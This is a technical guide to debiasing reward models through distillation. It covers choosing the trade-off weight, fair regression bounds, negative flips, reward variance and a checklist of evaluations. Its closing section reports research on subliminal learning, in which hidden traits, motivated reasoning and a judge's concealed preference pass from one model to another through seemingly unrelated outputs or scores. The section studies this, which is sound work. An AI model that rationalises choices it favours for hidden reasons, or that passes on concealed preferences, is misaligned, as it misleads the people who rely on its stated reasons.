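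| RBMD | Probabilities | No | Yes | Differences between groups that an adversary can detect |
| BiasReducer | Final representation and head | No | Yes, to set the strength | Attributes with a linear signal in the representation |
| Fair Feature Distillation | Internal features | No | Yes | Differences between groups within a class |
| FRD | Scores | No | Yes, for relevance | Exposure out of proportion to relevance |
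| Post-hoc calibration | Scores | Yes | No | The average effect of a measured attribute, including curves |
| CIRM | Internal activations | No | Yes, for tuning | Surface features that individual neurons track |
| SteerRM | Internal activations and a matching autoencoder | No | No, but it needs matched pairs | Styles that the autoencoder separates from content |

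## Setting the weight between old scores and bias removal

The trade-off weight λ determines how large the change is, whichever part of the model a developer modifies. If λ is too small, most of the bias remains, and if it is too large, training can remove real distinctions between good and bad answers. A developer can't tell from the training loss which values are too small or too large.

### A worked example

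Suppose each answer has a true quality Q and a bias attribute A, such as length, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The original score is f = Q + 0.5A, so an answer gains half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. The modified model subtracts a multiple c of the attribute:

g = f − cA = Q + (0.5 − c)A.

The average squared distance between new and old scores is c². With squared covariance as the penalty, training minimises

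c² + λ × Cov(g, A)².

If quality and length are unrelated, Cov(g, A) = 0.5 − c, and the best choice is c = 0.5λ / (1 + λ). The remaining length bonus is then 0.5 / (1 + λ), which is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.10 at λ = 4. It never reaches zero, because reducing an already small bias barely lowers the squared penalty but still increases the distillation term.

If longer answers really are somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3 between Q and A, the covariance includes both this real link and the bias. It becomes 0.8 − c, and the best choice is c = 0.8λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 5/3, this removes exactly the unjustified half point. A larger λ also removes points that long answers deserve. In the table, "error" is the average squared difference between the new score and the true quality.

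| λ | Unrelated: length bonus left | Unrelated: error | Correlated: length bonus left | Correlated: covariance with length | Correlated: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 5/3 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.003 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |

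In this example, the right λ is the size of the bias divided by the size of the real link, or 0.5 / 0.3. If there is no real link, a larger λ is always better.

The developer cannot tell from the old scores or the penalty which case applies. Suppose quality and length are correlated, so that Q = 0.3A + R, where R is the part of quality unrelated to length. The original score is then R + 0.8A. Someone who believes that Q is the true quality would remove 0.5A from it as bias, while someone who believes that R is the true quality would remove the whole 0.8A. Both people see the same scores and lengths, so both terms of the loss have the same values for them at every λ. They disagree only about what a good answer is, and to settle that they need either trustworthy judgements of quality or a decision about what should count.

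A small number of such judgements can be enough to choose a useful λ. With 100 answers, an estimate of the 0.3 correlation is typically off by about 0.09, so it could easily fall anywhere between 0.12 and 0.48. A developer would set λ to 5.7 based on the lower estimate, or 0.67 based on the higher one. Although these values are far apart, either one reduces the error from 0.25 to about 0.03.

### What full independence costs

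Research on fair regression gives the smallest loss of accuracy needed to remove a dependence completely. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, look for the most accurate predictor whose outputs have the same distribution in every group. They prove that, of all predictors meeting this condition, it is also the closest to the best unconstrained predictor. The reasoning resembles that behind FRAPPÉ's theorem, but here the predictor can have any form.

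Their solution works by rank, and they illustrate it with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up a quarter of all candidates. The model predicts $40,000 for the median minority candidate and $48,000 for the median majority candidate. The closest fair predictor gives both the average of the two, weighted by group size:

0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 48,000 = $46,000.

It does the same at every other rank. Candidates in the same group therefore stay in the same order, and the average prediction across the population doesn't change. The method needs each candidate's group, but no labels beyond those used to train the original model.

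*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) reaches the same result and applies the procedure to any existing model. It also gives an exact formula for the smallest average squared change in the predictions that makes a model treat the groups alike. If the salary gap is $8,000 at every rank, minority predictions rise by $6,000 and majority predictions fall by $2,000, a root-mean-square change of about $3,460. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) builds on these results to handle causal definitions of fairness.

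The accuracy guarantee applies only if the original model is the best possible predictor. For an ordinary reward model, the procedure still finds the independent scores closest to the original ones, but other independent scores may be more accurate.

### Partial removal

A developer may not want full independence. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, describe the best compromises. They measure unfairness by the squared distance between the groups' score distributions and a common average distribution, matching scores by rank. For the original model, this equals the full price of independence. If g₀ is the closest independent predictor, the best predictor that keeps a share α of the original unfairness is a blend:

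g = √α × f + (1 − √α) × g₀.

The blend's squared distance from f is (1 − √α)² times the squared distance at full bias removal. No other predictor has both less unfairness and a smaller distance from f. Adding the unfairness to the loss with weight λ gives the blend with α = 1 / (1 + λ)². The worked example follows the same formulas, and its squared distance at full bias removal is 0.64 when quality and length are correlated.

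Halving the unfairness adds only about 8.6% of the error that removing all of it would add, which Chzhen and Schreuder present as a good reason to accept partial fairness. This halving is less impressive than it sounds because their measure of unfairness is squared, so half the unfairness still leaves 71% of the gap between the groups' scores. With the earlier one-point flattery bonus and β = 2, the flattering answer would still be 4.1 times as likely as an equally good one, compared with 7.4 times before the correction. Halving the gap itself takes λ = 1 and adds a quarter of the error of full removal. Removing the last part of the bias still adds the most error, so it often makes sense to stop short of zero.

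With these formulas, someone who has computed g₀ can produce the best model for any λ by blending two columns of scores, without any more training. This is exact only for this penalty and for separate groups, but with other methods, blending the old scores with those of a strongly debiased model is still an easy first experiment.

The data also influence which group's scores change most. The two median candidates meet at $46,000 if the weights are proportional to group size, $44,000 if they are equal, and $42,000 if they are inversely proportional to group size. Chzhen and Schreuder leave this choice to the user. Averaging the distillation term over the training data weights the groups by size, so the rarer group's scores move further. If nine-tenths of the training answers are long, debiasing will mostly raise the scores of short answers rather than lower those of long ones. This matters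 for a model with a fixed cut-off, but not for a reward model that only compares answers to the same prompt.

More data won't recover the accuracy lost by requiring independence, but it will reduce the error in estimating unfairness. To keep the true unfairness below a limit with high probability, Chzhen and Schreuder set a stricter limit on the data they have. The adjustment is larger when the data are noisy or the original unfairness is small.

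### When the cost is only apparent

The theory measures any drop in performance against the labels. If the people who supplied the labels share the model's bias, some of the measured drop is really an improvement.

In the worked example, suppose quality and length are unrelated but raters give longer answers a bonus, so their judgements follow Q + 0.5A plus random noise. Assume these quantities are all normally distributed, with enough noise that the original model agrees with the raters on 75% of pairs. Replacing it with a perfect model, which scores every answer by its quality alone, would lower agreement by 3.2 points, to 71.8%. If the raters were equally noisy but ignored length, the same replacement would raise agreement by 2.9 points, from 70.3% to 73.2%.

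Studies of fair classification have found this reversal. *ABCFair* (2024) trained models on biased labels from a school performance dataset that also has unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on biased labels also did worse on the unbiased ones, so choosing λ by accuracy on biased labels could favour the wrong model. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes an earlier study by Wick and colleagues that simulated fair test labels and found that fairness and accuracy rose together.

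*How to be fair?* (2024) goes further and calls the trade-off false, because researchers measure both accuracy and fairness on data they assume to be biased. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there always exist ideal data distributions on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate, and argues that researchers should measure accuracy on such data.

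The trade-off is sometimes real, although it is right to distrust biased test labels. A proof that an ideal distribution exists doesn't show that people's considered judgements would follow it. When longer answers really are better, raising λ from 5/3 to 9 increases the error from 0 to 0.05, and this increase would be measurable with perfect labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* cites a result by Menon and Williamson that applies here, which is that full accuracy and full fairness are possible together only if the attribute and the true outcome are independent.

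A developer who suspects that the measured loss in preference accuracy comes from faulty labels can have careful raters re-judge some of the pairs on which the old and new models disagree. Only these pairs can change the accuracy. If the raters side with the new model on most of them, the loss came from the labels.

### Putting λ on a usable scale

The effect of a given λ depends on the units of the two terms. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the distillation term 100 times larger. If the bias term is squared covariance, it grows by the same factor, so the balance stays the same. Mutual information and correlation don't change, so with either of them λ would have to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. Chzhen and Schreuder's measure also grows with the square of the scores, which they count as an advantage over common alternatives that ignore scale.

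Squared covariance has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the units of the attribute. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words multiplies the penalty by 10,000. Dividing the attribute by its standard deviation avoids this. The effective λ also becomes 1,000 times smaller if the formula averages the squared distances but you sum them over a batch of 1,000 answers.

Mannering and colleagues set λ to 8 times the variance of the scores, which is equivalent to a λ of about 4 in the worked example. For normally distributed quantities with a weak correlation ρ, mutual information is about ρ²/2, so their penalty is roughly 4ρ² times the variance of the scores, or 4 times the squared covariance with a standardised attribute. The formula then predicts that a fifth of the correlation will remain. Across their 20 combinations of reward model and image generator, the average correlation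 fell from 0.22 to 0.05, so about a quarter remained. Most of the remaining dependence on attractiveness is therefore expected from this λ and does not indicate a failure of training.

The effect of λ also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty uses the absolute value of the covariance instead of its square, the best choice in the unrelated case is c = λ/2 until λ reaches 1, where the bias disappears completely. With the squared covariance, half of the bias would remain at λ = 1. A value of λ from one paper is therefore a poor guide for a method with a different penalty.

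### Choosing a value

Since the formulas are exact only in simple cases, a developer usually has to train models with several values of λ and compare them. It makes sense to space the values by factors of about three. In the unrelated case, values of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 would leave about 91%, 77%, 50%, 25%, 9% and 3% of the bias. A run with λ = 0 is also worth including. If it starts from an exact copy of the original model, the scores should stay the same, so any change points to a fault in the training setup.

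The developer can plot the remaining bias and the accuracy for each value of the weight. Sanford and colleagues do this for their estimates of forest cover. They use cross-fitting, in which they split the labelled data into three parts, train on two, test on the third and rotate. Raising the adversary's weight from 0 to 1 quickly removed the bias. The prediction error rose with the weight when the main model was a logistic regression, but fell when it was a three-layer neural network, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting. The curve for one model may therefore be a poor guide to the curve for another. A full sweep takes a lot of compute for a large network, but Ţifrea and colleagues found that a small correction often gives the same trade-off curve as full retraining, so the developer may be able to find a promising range with less compute by sweeping the correction instead.

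If the validation labels are free of the bias, the developer can choose the λ that gives the highest accuracy on them. In the correlated case, this would be λ = 5/3. If the labels are less trustworthy, a common rule is to choose the least biased model whose loss of accuracy stays within a set limit. The developer sets this limit in advance so that it can't be adjusted later to justify a favourite result.

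Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a limit of half a percentage point. They study systems in which a scoring model, called a reranker, selects the retrieved documents that a language model uses to answer questions. Each question has two correct answers, a man and a woman, and they measure how much more often the system names only one than only the other.

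Each of nine topics has its own copy of the reranker, trained with two loss terms. The first raises the scores of documents that support the gender the system neglects, and the second is the squared distance from the old scores. The weight multiplies the second term, so a larger weight means less change. The first term stays active after the bias reaches zero, so the weight and learning rate also have to prevent overcorrection. Four weights and four learning rates are tried for each topic. Among the combinations that lower the share of fully correct answers by no more than 0.5 points, the one with the smallest gender gap on validation data is kept.

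On test questions, the average gap fell from 1.7 to 0.8 percentage points, and the share of fully correct answers was almost unchanged, at 55.2% compared with 55.1%. Without the distillation term, the same selection rule reduced the gap only to 1.4 points, because larger training steps usually overshot or lowered accuracy too much, so the rule selected smaller ones. Distilling the old scores therefore helped remove the bias by allowing a larger correction.

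A small limit can also leave much of a bias in place if the labels share it. With the biased raters from the earlier example, a limit of half a point would mean stopping at a λ of about 0.7, which removes only 41% of the length bonus. A limit of two points would allow about 80% to be removed, and removing all of it would require 3.2 points. The developer should therefore set the limit using labels that don't share the bias, or make it large enough to allow for disagreement with biased raters.

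Enforcing a limit of half a point also takes a lot of validation data. If two models disagree on 5% of pairs, the measured difference in their accuracy is typically off by about 0.7 points with 1,000 pairs and 0.16 points with 20,000. The more settings a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best result is partly due to chance. If 16 settings are equally good and each measurement of bias is typically off by half a point, the one that measures best will look about 0.9 points better than it is. Final results should therefore come from test data that played no part in the choice, as Park and colleagues' do. On their test questions about medicine, the chosen reranker slightly increased the gender gap.

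One λ may not suit every bias or every kind of input. Park and colleagues found that the system favoured men on some of the nine topics and women on others, and a single reranker trained for all of them didn't reduce the average gap. Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer with a separate editing strength for each attribute and with one shared strength. Separate strengths raised accuracy on their three benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, while the shared one raised it by 5.0, 9.7 and 4.2. But removing the full covariance with no tuning did best on the first benchmark, raising accuracy by 7.7 points, so a strength tuned on one dataset isn't necessarily the best for another.

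Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between two values of λ is due to chance. *ABCFair* averages results over five seeds, each with a different split of the data, and plots the spread. Sanford and colleagues retrained each model on 100 resampled datasets and found that ignoring the variation between training runs made the estimates look far more precise than they were. Their adversarial models usually came closer to the true effect than the standard model, but in some runs the standard model did better. A good average for one λ doesn't guarantee that every model trained with it is good, so a developer who will deploy only one should check that one.

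## Checking whether performance was preserved

A small average distance between the new and old scores, as reported during training, limits how much average accuracy can fall. But the model can still change which answer it ranks first or how it scores a rare kind of input, and its usefulness often depends on such details.

### Rankings

If no score moves by more than e, the gap between two answers changes by at most 2e, when one score rises by e and the other falls by e. Any pair whose original gap was larger than 2e therefore keeps its order. If e is 0.3, an answer that led by 0.7 points still leads, but one that led by 0.5 may not. The number of pairs with original gaps of at most 2e is an upper limit on how many comparisons changed, and counting them requires no labels.

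This guarantee depends on the largest change in score, whereas training minimises the average change. For example, 99 of 100 answers to a prompt might keep their scores while the other rises from 1.0 to 4.0, overtaking the previous top answer at 3.5. The root-mean-square change is only 0.3, and at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs change order. Yet a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer now gets one that the original model scored 2.5 points below its top answer. If this happened on every prompt, the root-mean-square change would still be 0.3, but the top answer would change on all of them.

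Small random changes to the scores also alter the top choice, but they lower the chosen answer's old score much less. If the 100 old scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and each score changes independently by typically 0.3 points, a different answer comes first about 40% of the time. The new winner is usually one that had nearly tied, so the chosen answer's old score drops by only about 0.1 points on average. Checking how far down the old ranking the new winners stood is therefore more informative than counting how often the winner changed. A large drop isn't always bad, since the old favourite may have won because of its length, so someone has to compare the two answers.

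Mannering and colleagues describe the changes to their image scores as minimal. But if scores and attractiveness are normally distributed, the change of 0.24 standard deviations for HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 reverses the order of about 8% of all pairs of images. A good correction might reverse these pairs, but checking that requires judgements of their image quality.

### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an input a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. For a reward model, the inputs are labelled pairs of answers, and

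negative flip rate = (pairs that f orders correctly and g orders wrongly) / (all pairs).

The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. Accuracy can therefore stay at 70% whether no pairs flip or 10% flip each way. In the FiMi-RM experiment with Qwen, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer was 7.1 percentage points lower than the standard model's, so at least 7.1% of those pairs must have been negative flips.

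The negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare models of different accuracy. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. If 3% of pairs are negative flips and the new model gets 30% wrong, a tenth of its errors are on pairs the old model got right.

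Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, measured negative flips in classifiers that they updated with more data. They compared training a new model from scratch with distilling the old model's predictions while learning from the labels, and required distillation to match the accuracy of training from scratch. Across 13 datasets, distillation reduced the negative flip rate by 21% to 55%. The rate fell from 12.5% to 7.2% on photographs of faces, and from 6.4% to 5.0% on film reviews. Starting from the old model's weights without distillation gave a lower rate on the film reviews, 3.9%. A debiased copy both starts from the old model's weights and distills its scores, but these experiments had no penalty pushing the new model away from its old answers, so debiasing may well cause more flips.

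Adam and colleagues reduced the rate on faces to 2.6% by running both models and combining their outputs. This suits ordinary updates better than debiasing, because using the old model's output can reintroduce the bias.

Removing a bias makes some negative flips unavoidable. Suppose the better of two answers is also the longer one. The original model scores its quality 0.1 points below the other's, but adds 0.5 points for length and so ranks the pair correctly. Without the bonus, the ranking is wrong because of an error the original model already made about quality. Pairs of equal length are a cleaner test, because the length bonus can't have helped the original model rank them. If many of those flip from right to wrong, the new model has probably lost some of its ability to judge quality.

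Two debiased models with the same accuracy and the same remaining bias can also flip different cases. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness methods by how many people's decisions changed, in which direction and for whom. It found significant differences between methods that looked alike on the usual measures. A developer choosing between two such models should check which cases each one flips and in which direction, as well as how many.

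### Uneven effects on subgroups

Flips may be concentrated in one kind of input. If 5% of the test pairs concern medicine and accuracy on them falls by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point.

The best-known evidence that distillation has uneven effects comes from *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024), which reports that distillation significantly affected as many as 41% of classes in image recognition. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained a small network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with and without a larger teacher. They varied the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A higher temperature gives softer targets. At a temperature of 10, the distilled student's accuracy relative to its own average differed significantly from the undistilled student's in 408 classes. Overall accuracy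 was 70.8% with distillation and 68.6% without it.

The 41% therefore measures how distillation changes a student, not how far the student departs from its teacher. The comparison with the teacher matters more for debiasing, and it found 314 affected classes at a temperature of 2 but only 86 at a temperature of 10. A 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 classes by chance, so 86 is only modestly above chance. Uneven effects can also be beneficial. In a smile-recognition test, the largest difference in error rates between younger and older people was 6.1 points without distillation and 5.0 with it, close to the teacher's 4.7.

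Later work on speech recognition is also fairly reassuring about distillation. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Whisper models with smaller distilled versions. The distilled versions had smaller gaps between demographic groups in 21 of 27 combinations of model pair, numerical precision and dataset, and most of the exceptions involved a single model pair.

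The gap between groups can narrow even when the model gets worse for both, though. When Ginjala and colleagues stored the weights of one Whisper model in four bits each, a form of compression that involves no distillation, the word error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African ones. The ratio between the two error rates fell from 2.6 to 2.3. Developers should therefore check the accuracy for each group as well as the gap.

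### Imperfect copies and inherited faults

A student can also fail to copy its teacher even when it has the capacity to. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled image classifiers into students with the same design. In one experiment, the student chose the same class as its teacher for only about 77% of new images. More training hardly helped, and after 5,000 passes through the training data, ten times the usual maximum, the student still disagreed with the teacher on 17% of the images it had trained on.

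How closely a student matched its teacher depended on the student's starting weights. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, agreement with the teacher on the training images stayed low, but with 37.5% it jumped to nearly 100%. Below that point, training settled into a different and worse solution. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

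This is encouraging for a developer who starts from a full copy, but one who also wants a smaller model has reason to be cautious. It may also be a reason to restart from the original weights for each value of λ, because a model that a strong penalty has pushed far from those weights might not return when the developer lowers the penalty.

A student can also agree closely with its teacher without having copied it well, because accurate models tend to give the same correct answers. Stanton and colleagues found that students trained to imitate one teacher often agreed with a different teacher almost as much as that teacher's own students did. A developer who finds that the old and new reward models agree on 85% of pairs should compare that figure with how often the old one agrees with an unrelated model of similar accuracy.

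Better copying does not always mean better performance. In some of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students of the same size as their teacher became less accurate as they copied it more closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that closer agreement went with larger benefits from distillation on small datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well the student performed.

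If a developer debiases a large model and then compresses it by copying its scores into a smaller one, the smaller model can also lose the debiasing. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on four datasets and found that students often relied more on misleading cues than their debiased teachers did. Starting the student from the teacher's weights helped, as did adding data. The developer should run the checks on the compressed model, even if the larger one passed them.

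A perfect copy has no negative flips, but it repeats all of the original model's mistakes. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) deals with image classifiers whose teachers had seen few examples of some classes. For one teacher and student, rebalancing the distillation loss instead of simply copying the teacher raised accuracy on the rare classes by 9.3 points and overall accuracy by 4.3. Measuring closeness to the old scores can't reveal mistakes that both models share. Finding them requires labels from another source, and the pairs that both models get wrong by those labels are the ones to read.

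### Training a language model on the new scores

The distillation term only controls the debiased reward model's scores on the inputs used for distillation. A language model trained on that model's scores will change its answers and may start to write ones unlike any in the distillation data. On those answers, the original and debiased reward models can give different scores, or they can agree and both be wrong.

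Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to what happens in training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that did about equally well on three standard benchmarks. When each was used to train a language model, its scores rose steadily, but one language model kept improving while the other became much worse at coding, science and following instructions. Testing whether a reward model can choose the best of several answers isn't enough either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well on this test, but two quickly led to worse answers when used in reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better language model.

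In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning generally makes an answer more likely only if it scores above the language model's current average. If the average is 1 and a reward model gives a terrible answer −1 instead of −3, the error does little harm. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping the language model from settling on it before finding a better one. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer still scores below the average. This version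 usually predicted the results better, though still not well. The same rule can help a developer decide which negative flips to examine first.

Their theory also implies that errors on very unlikely answers hardly matter. This guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so errors on answers that were too rare to matter at the start may matter later.

### Why the spread of the scores matters

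Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank three answers in the same order as 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99, but the second set gives a language model almost nothing to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers a language model is likely to give to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

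(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles, however accurate the reward model is.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained others to predict them from preference pairs. Some of these models learned from the language model's own answers, some from answers in an existing dataset, and some from both. The researchers also made a compressed version of the true scores, which kept their order but shrank the gaps between them, and then put all the scores on a common scale.

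| Scores used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on both, half each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

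The compressed scores improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. This advantage doesn't last, because with an imperfect model the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy either. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own scores, but not in the true ones.

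The table also shows why the choice of test data matters. Of the three imperfect models, the one trained on the existing dataset was the most accurate on that dataset and the least accurate on the answers it would have to score in training.

Removing a bias can lower reward variance because the bias contributed to the differences between scores. Suppose the answers to a prompt are similar in quality, so that quality differences contribute only 0.04 to the reward variance, while a length bonus unrelated to quality contributes 0.25. Removing the bonus lowers the variance from 0.29 to 0.04 and nearly doubles the minimum time in the theorem. The score differences due to quality are as large as before, and the change removes only the incentive to write longer answers, as the developer intended.

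A fall in the total variance is therefore not worrying in itself, but debiasing can also shrink the differences due to quality, for example through softened targets or a covariance penalty. The developer can check for this by comparing the variance of the old and new models' scores among answers of about the same length to the same prompt. If it has fallen, the new model has probably lost useful distinctions. Multiplying the scores by a constant can restore their spread and undo a uniform shrinkage, but it can't bring back distinctions that the model no longer makes.

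Reward variance also depends on the language model, since a reward model may clearly separate one model's typical answers but give another's nearly identical scores. Razin and colleagues found that different language models did best with different reward models. Reward variance doesn't matter if the developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, because a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that, however small the differences between its scores.

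### A checklist

The checks below are in rough order from least to most demanding, and a model that fails an early one may not be worth testing further.

1. Measure preference accuracy separately on the biased subset, the unbiased subset and pairs with equal values of the bias attribute. Use labels that don't come from the original model. A fall on the biased subset alone may only reflect the lost shortcut, but a fall on the equal pairs needs an explanation.
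2. List the negative flips and read them, starting with the pairs that had the largest old gaps. Near-ties can flip by accident, whereas a large reversal means that the model has changed its judgement.
3. Break the results down by subject, language and type of request, using groups chosen in advance. With only 100 pairs in a group, a change of 3 points may well be chance.
4. Compare the top-ranked answers, using as many candidates per prompt as the finished system will. Have people judge the old and new winners without knowing which is which.
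5. Repeat the first four checks on new data, including answers from the language model that will train on the scores. If the new scores are further from the old ones there, add those answers to the distillation data. The original model can score them without any new labels, though its scores may be less reliable on unfamiliar text.
6. Train a small language model on the old scores and another on the new ones, with the same prompts, settings and score scale, and repeat each run with several random seeds. At regular intervals, have people or an independent model judge the answers, because the reward can keep rising while quality falls. Continue past the planned end of training to see whether quality collapses soon afterwards.

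## Checking whether the bias is gone

A model can pass all these performance checks and still have its old bias. A small debiasing term at the end of training means only that one measure of dependence is low on one set of inputs. The bias can remain on inputs outside that set, or in a form the measure doesn't detect. It can also come back when someone trains the model further.

### Where the penalty has no data

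Suppose the original model adds half a point to padded answers in both chat and programming, but the developer has counterfactual pairs only for chat. The penalty shrinks the bonus in chat. In programming, only the distillation term applies, and it rewards keeping the bonus. A large network can easily distinguish chat from programming, so it can shrink the bonus in chat while keeping it in programming.

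A two-parameter correction avoids this because it changes the length bonus equally everywhere. With a larger model, the developer can hold back the pairs for one subject, train on the rest and measure the bonus in that subject. If the bonus is still near half a point, the debiasing doesn't generalise, and the final model needs pairs from every subject it will score.

The distillation term can also pull the bias back less directly. Let u be the small difference between the modified model's weights and the original's, and let ∇f(x) be the vector of rates at which the score of x changes with each weight. The two models' scores for x then differ by about ∇f(x) · u. A gradient step of size η on the average squared difference changes u, and the dot product of that change with u is

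−2η × average of (∇f(x) · u)².

This is never positive, so for small differences distillation never moves the weights further from the biased original and usually moves them back towards it. That holds even if all the distillation answers have the same length. Whether the length bonus returns depends on how much the weights behind it also affect the scores of those answers. The developer can test this by training the finished model on the distillation term alone, using answers of equal length, and checking whether the bonus grows.

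### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Language models can acquire a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards anything that isn't a number. A student fine-tuned on the lists then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation resembles the calculation above: if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student in the direction of the teacher's own training.

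Shared starting weights help a lot but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with versions of Pythia, a small language model with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

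| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A debiased copy of a reward model belongs in the first row. Transfer was also more consistent and needed less training when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This is closer to ordinary distillation than learning from sampled numbers. Excluding animal names from the training loss sharply reduced transfer but didn't always eliminate it.

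In other experiments, transfer depended on the training method, the model and the prompt. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Transfer was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Even when a trait did transfer, how often it appeared often depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a user's question) as in training, and in 13% when it had none, compared with a baseline of 9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank methods such as LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all of Pythia's weights, so it doesn't require LoRA. A developer can't predict from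 these studies whether a particular trait will transfer.

*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, posted 30 November 2026) studies motivated reasoning, in which a model makes up a justification for a choice it favours for other reasons. The teacher was a version of the language model Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised choosing them. Three different student models trained on its reasoning and answers became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even when every training dilemma allowed either choice, so that no answer broke a rule. The training text was still about gambles, which makes the result less surprising than a preference for cats passing through number data. But it means that removing every example of bad behaviour from the distillation data may not be enough. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning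 in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about filtering by content.

All these students were language models, which learn from long texts or from thousands of probabilities at a time. A reward model's score is a single number, so each example contains much less information about the teacher, and transfer through scores has to be tested separately. Two studies are closer to this case. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a small image classifier with the same initial weights as its teacher acquired the teacher's trait by copying only auxiliary outputs, which are not used for classification.

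In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, each given a single score by a judge with a hidden preference. The language model acquired the preference through the scores alone. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were built from other data or on another model. The transfer they did find is a reason to check what a language model learns from a debiased reward model. Neither study tested whether one scoring model acquires hidden traits by copying another's scores.

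### Copying a debiased model into a smaller one

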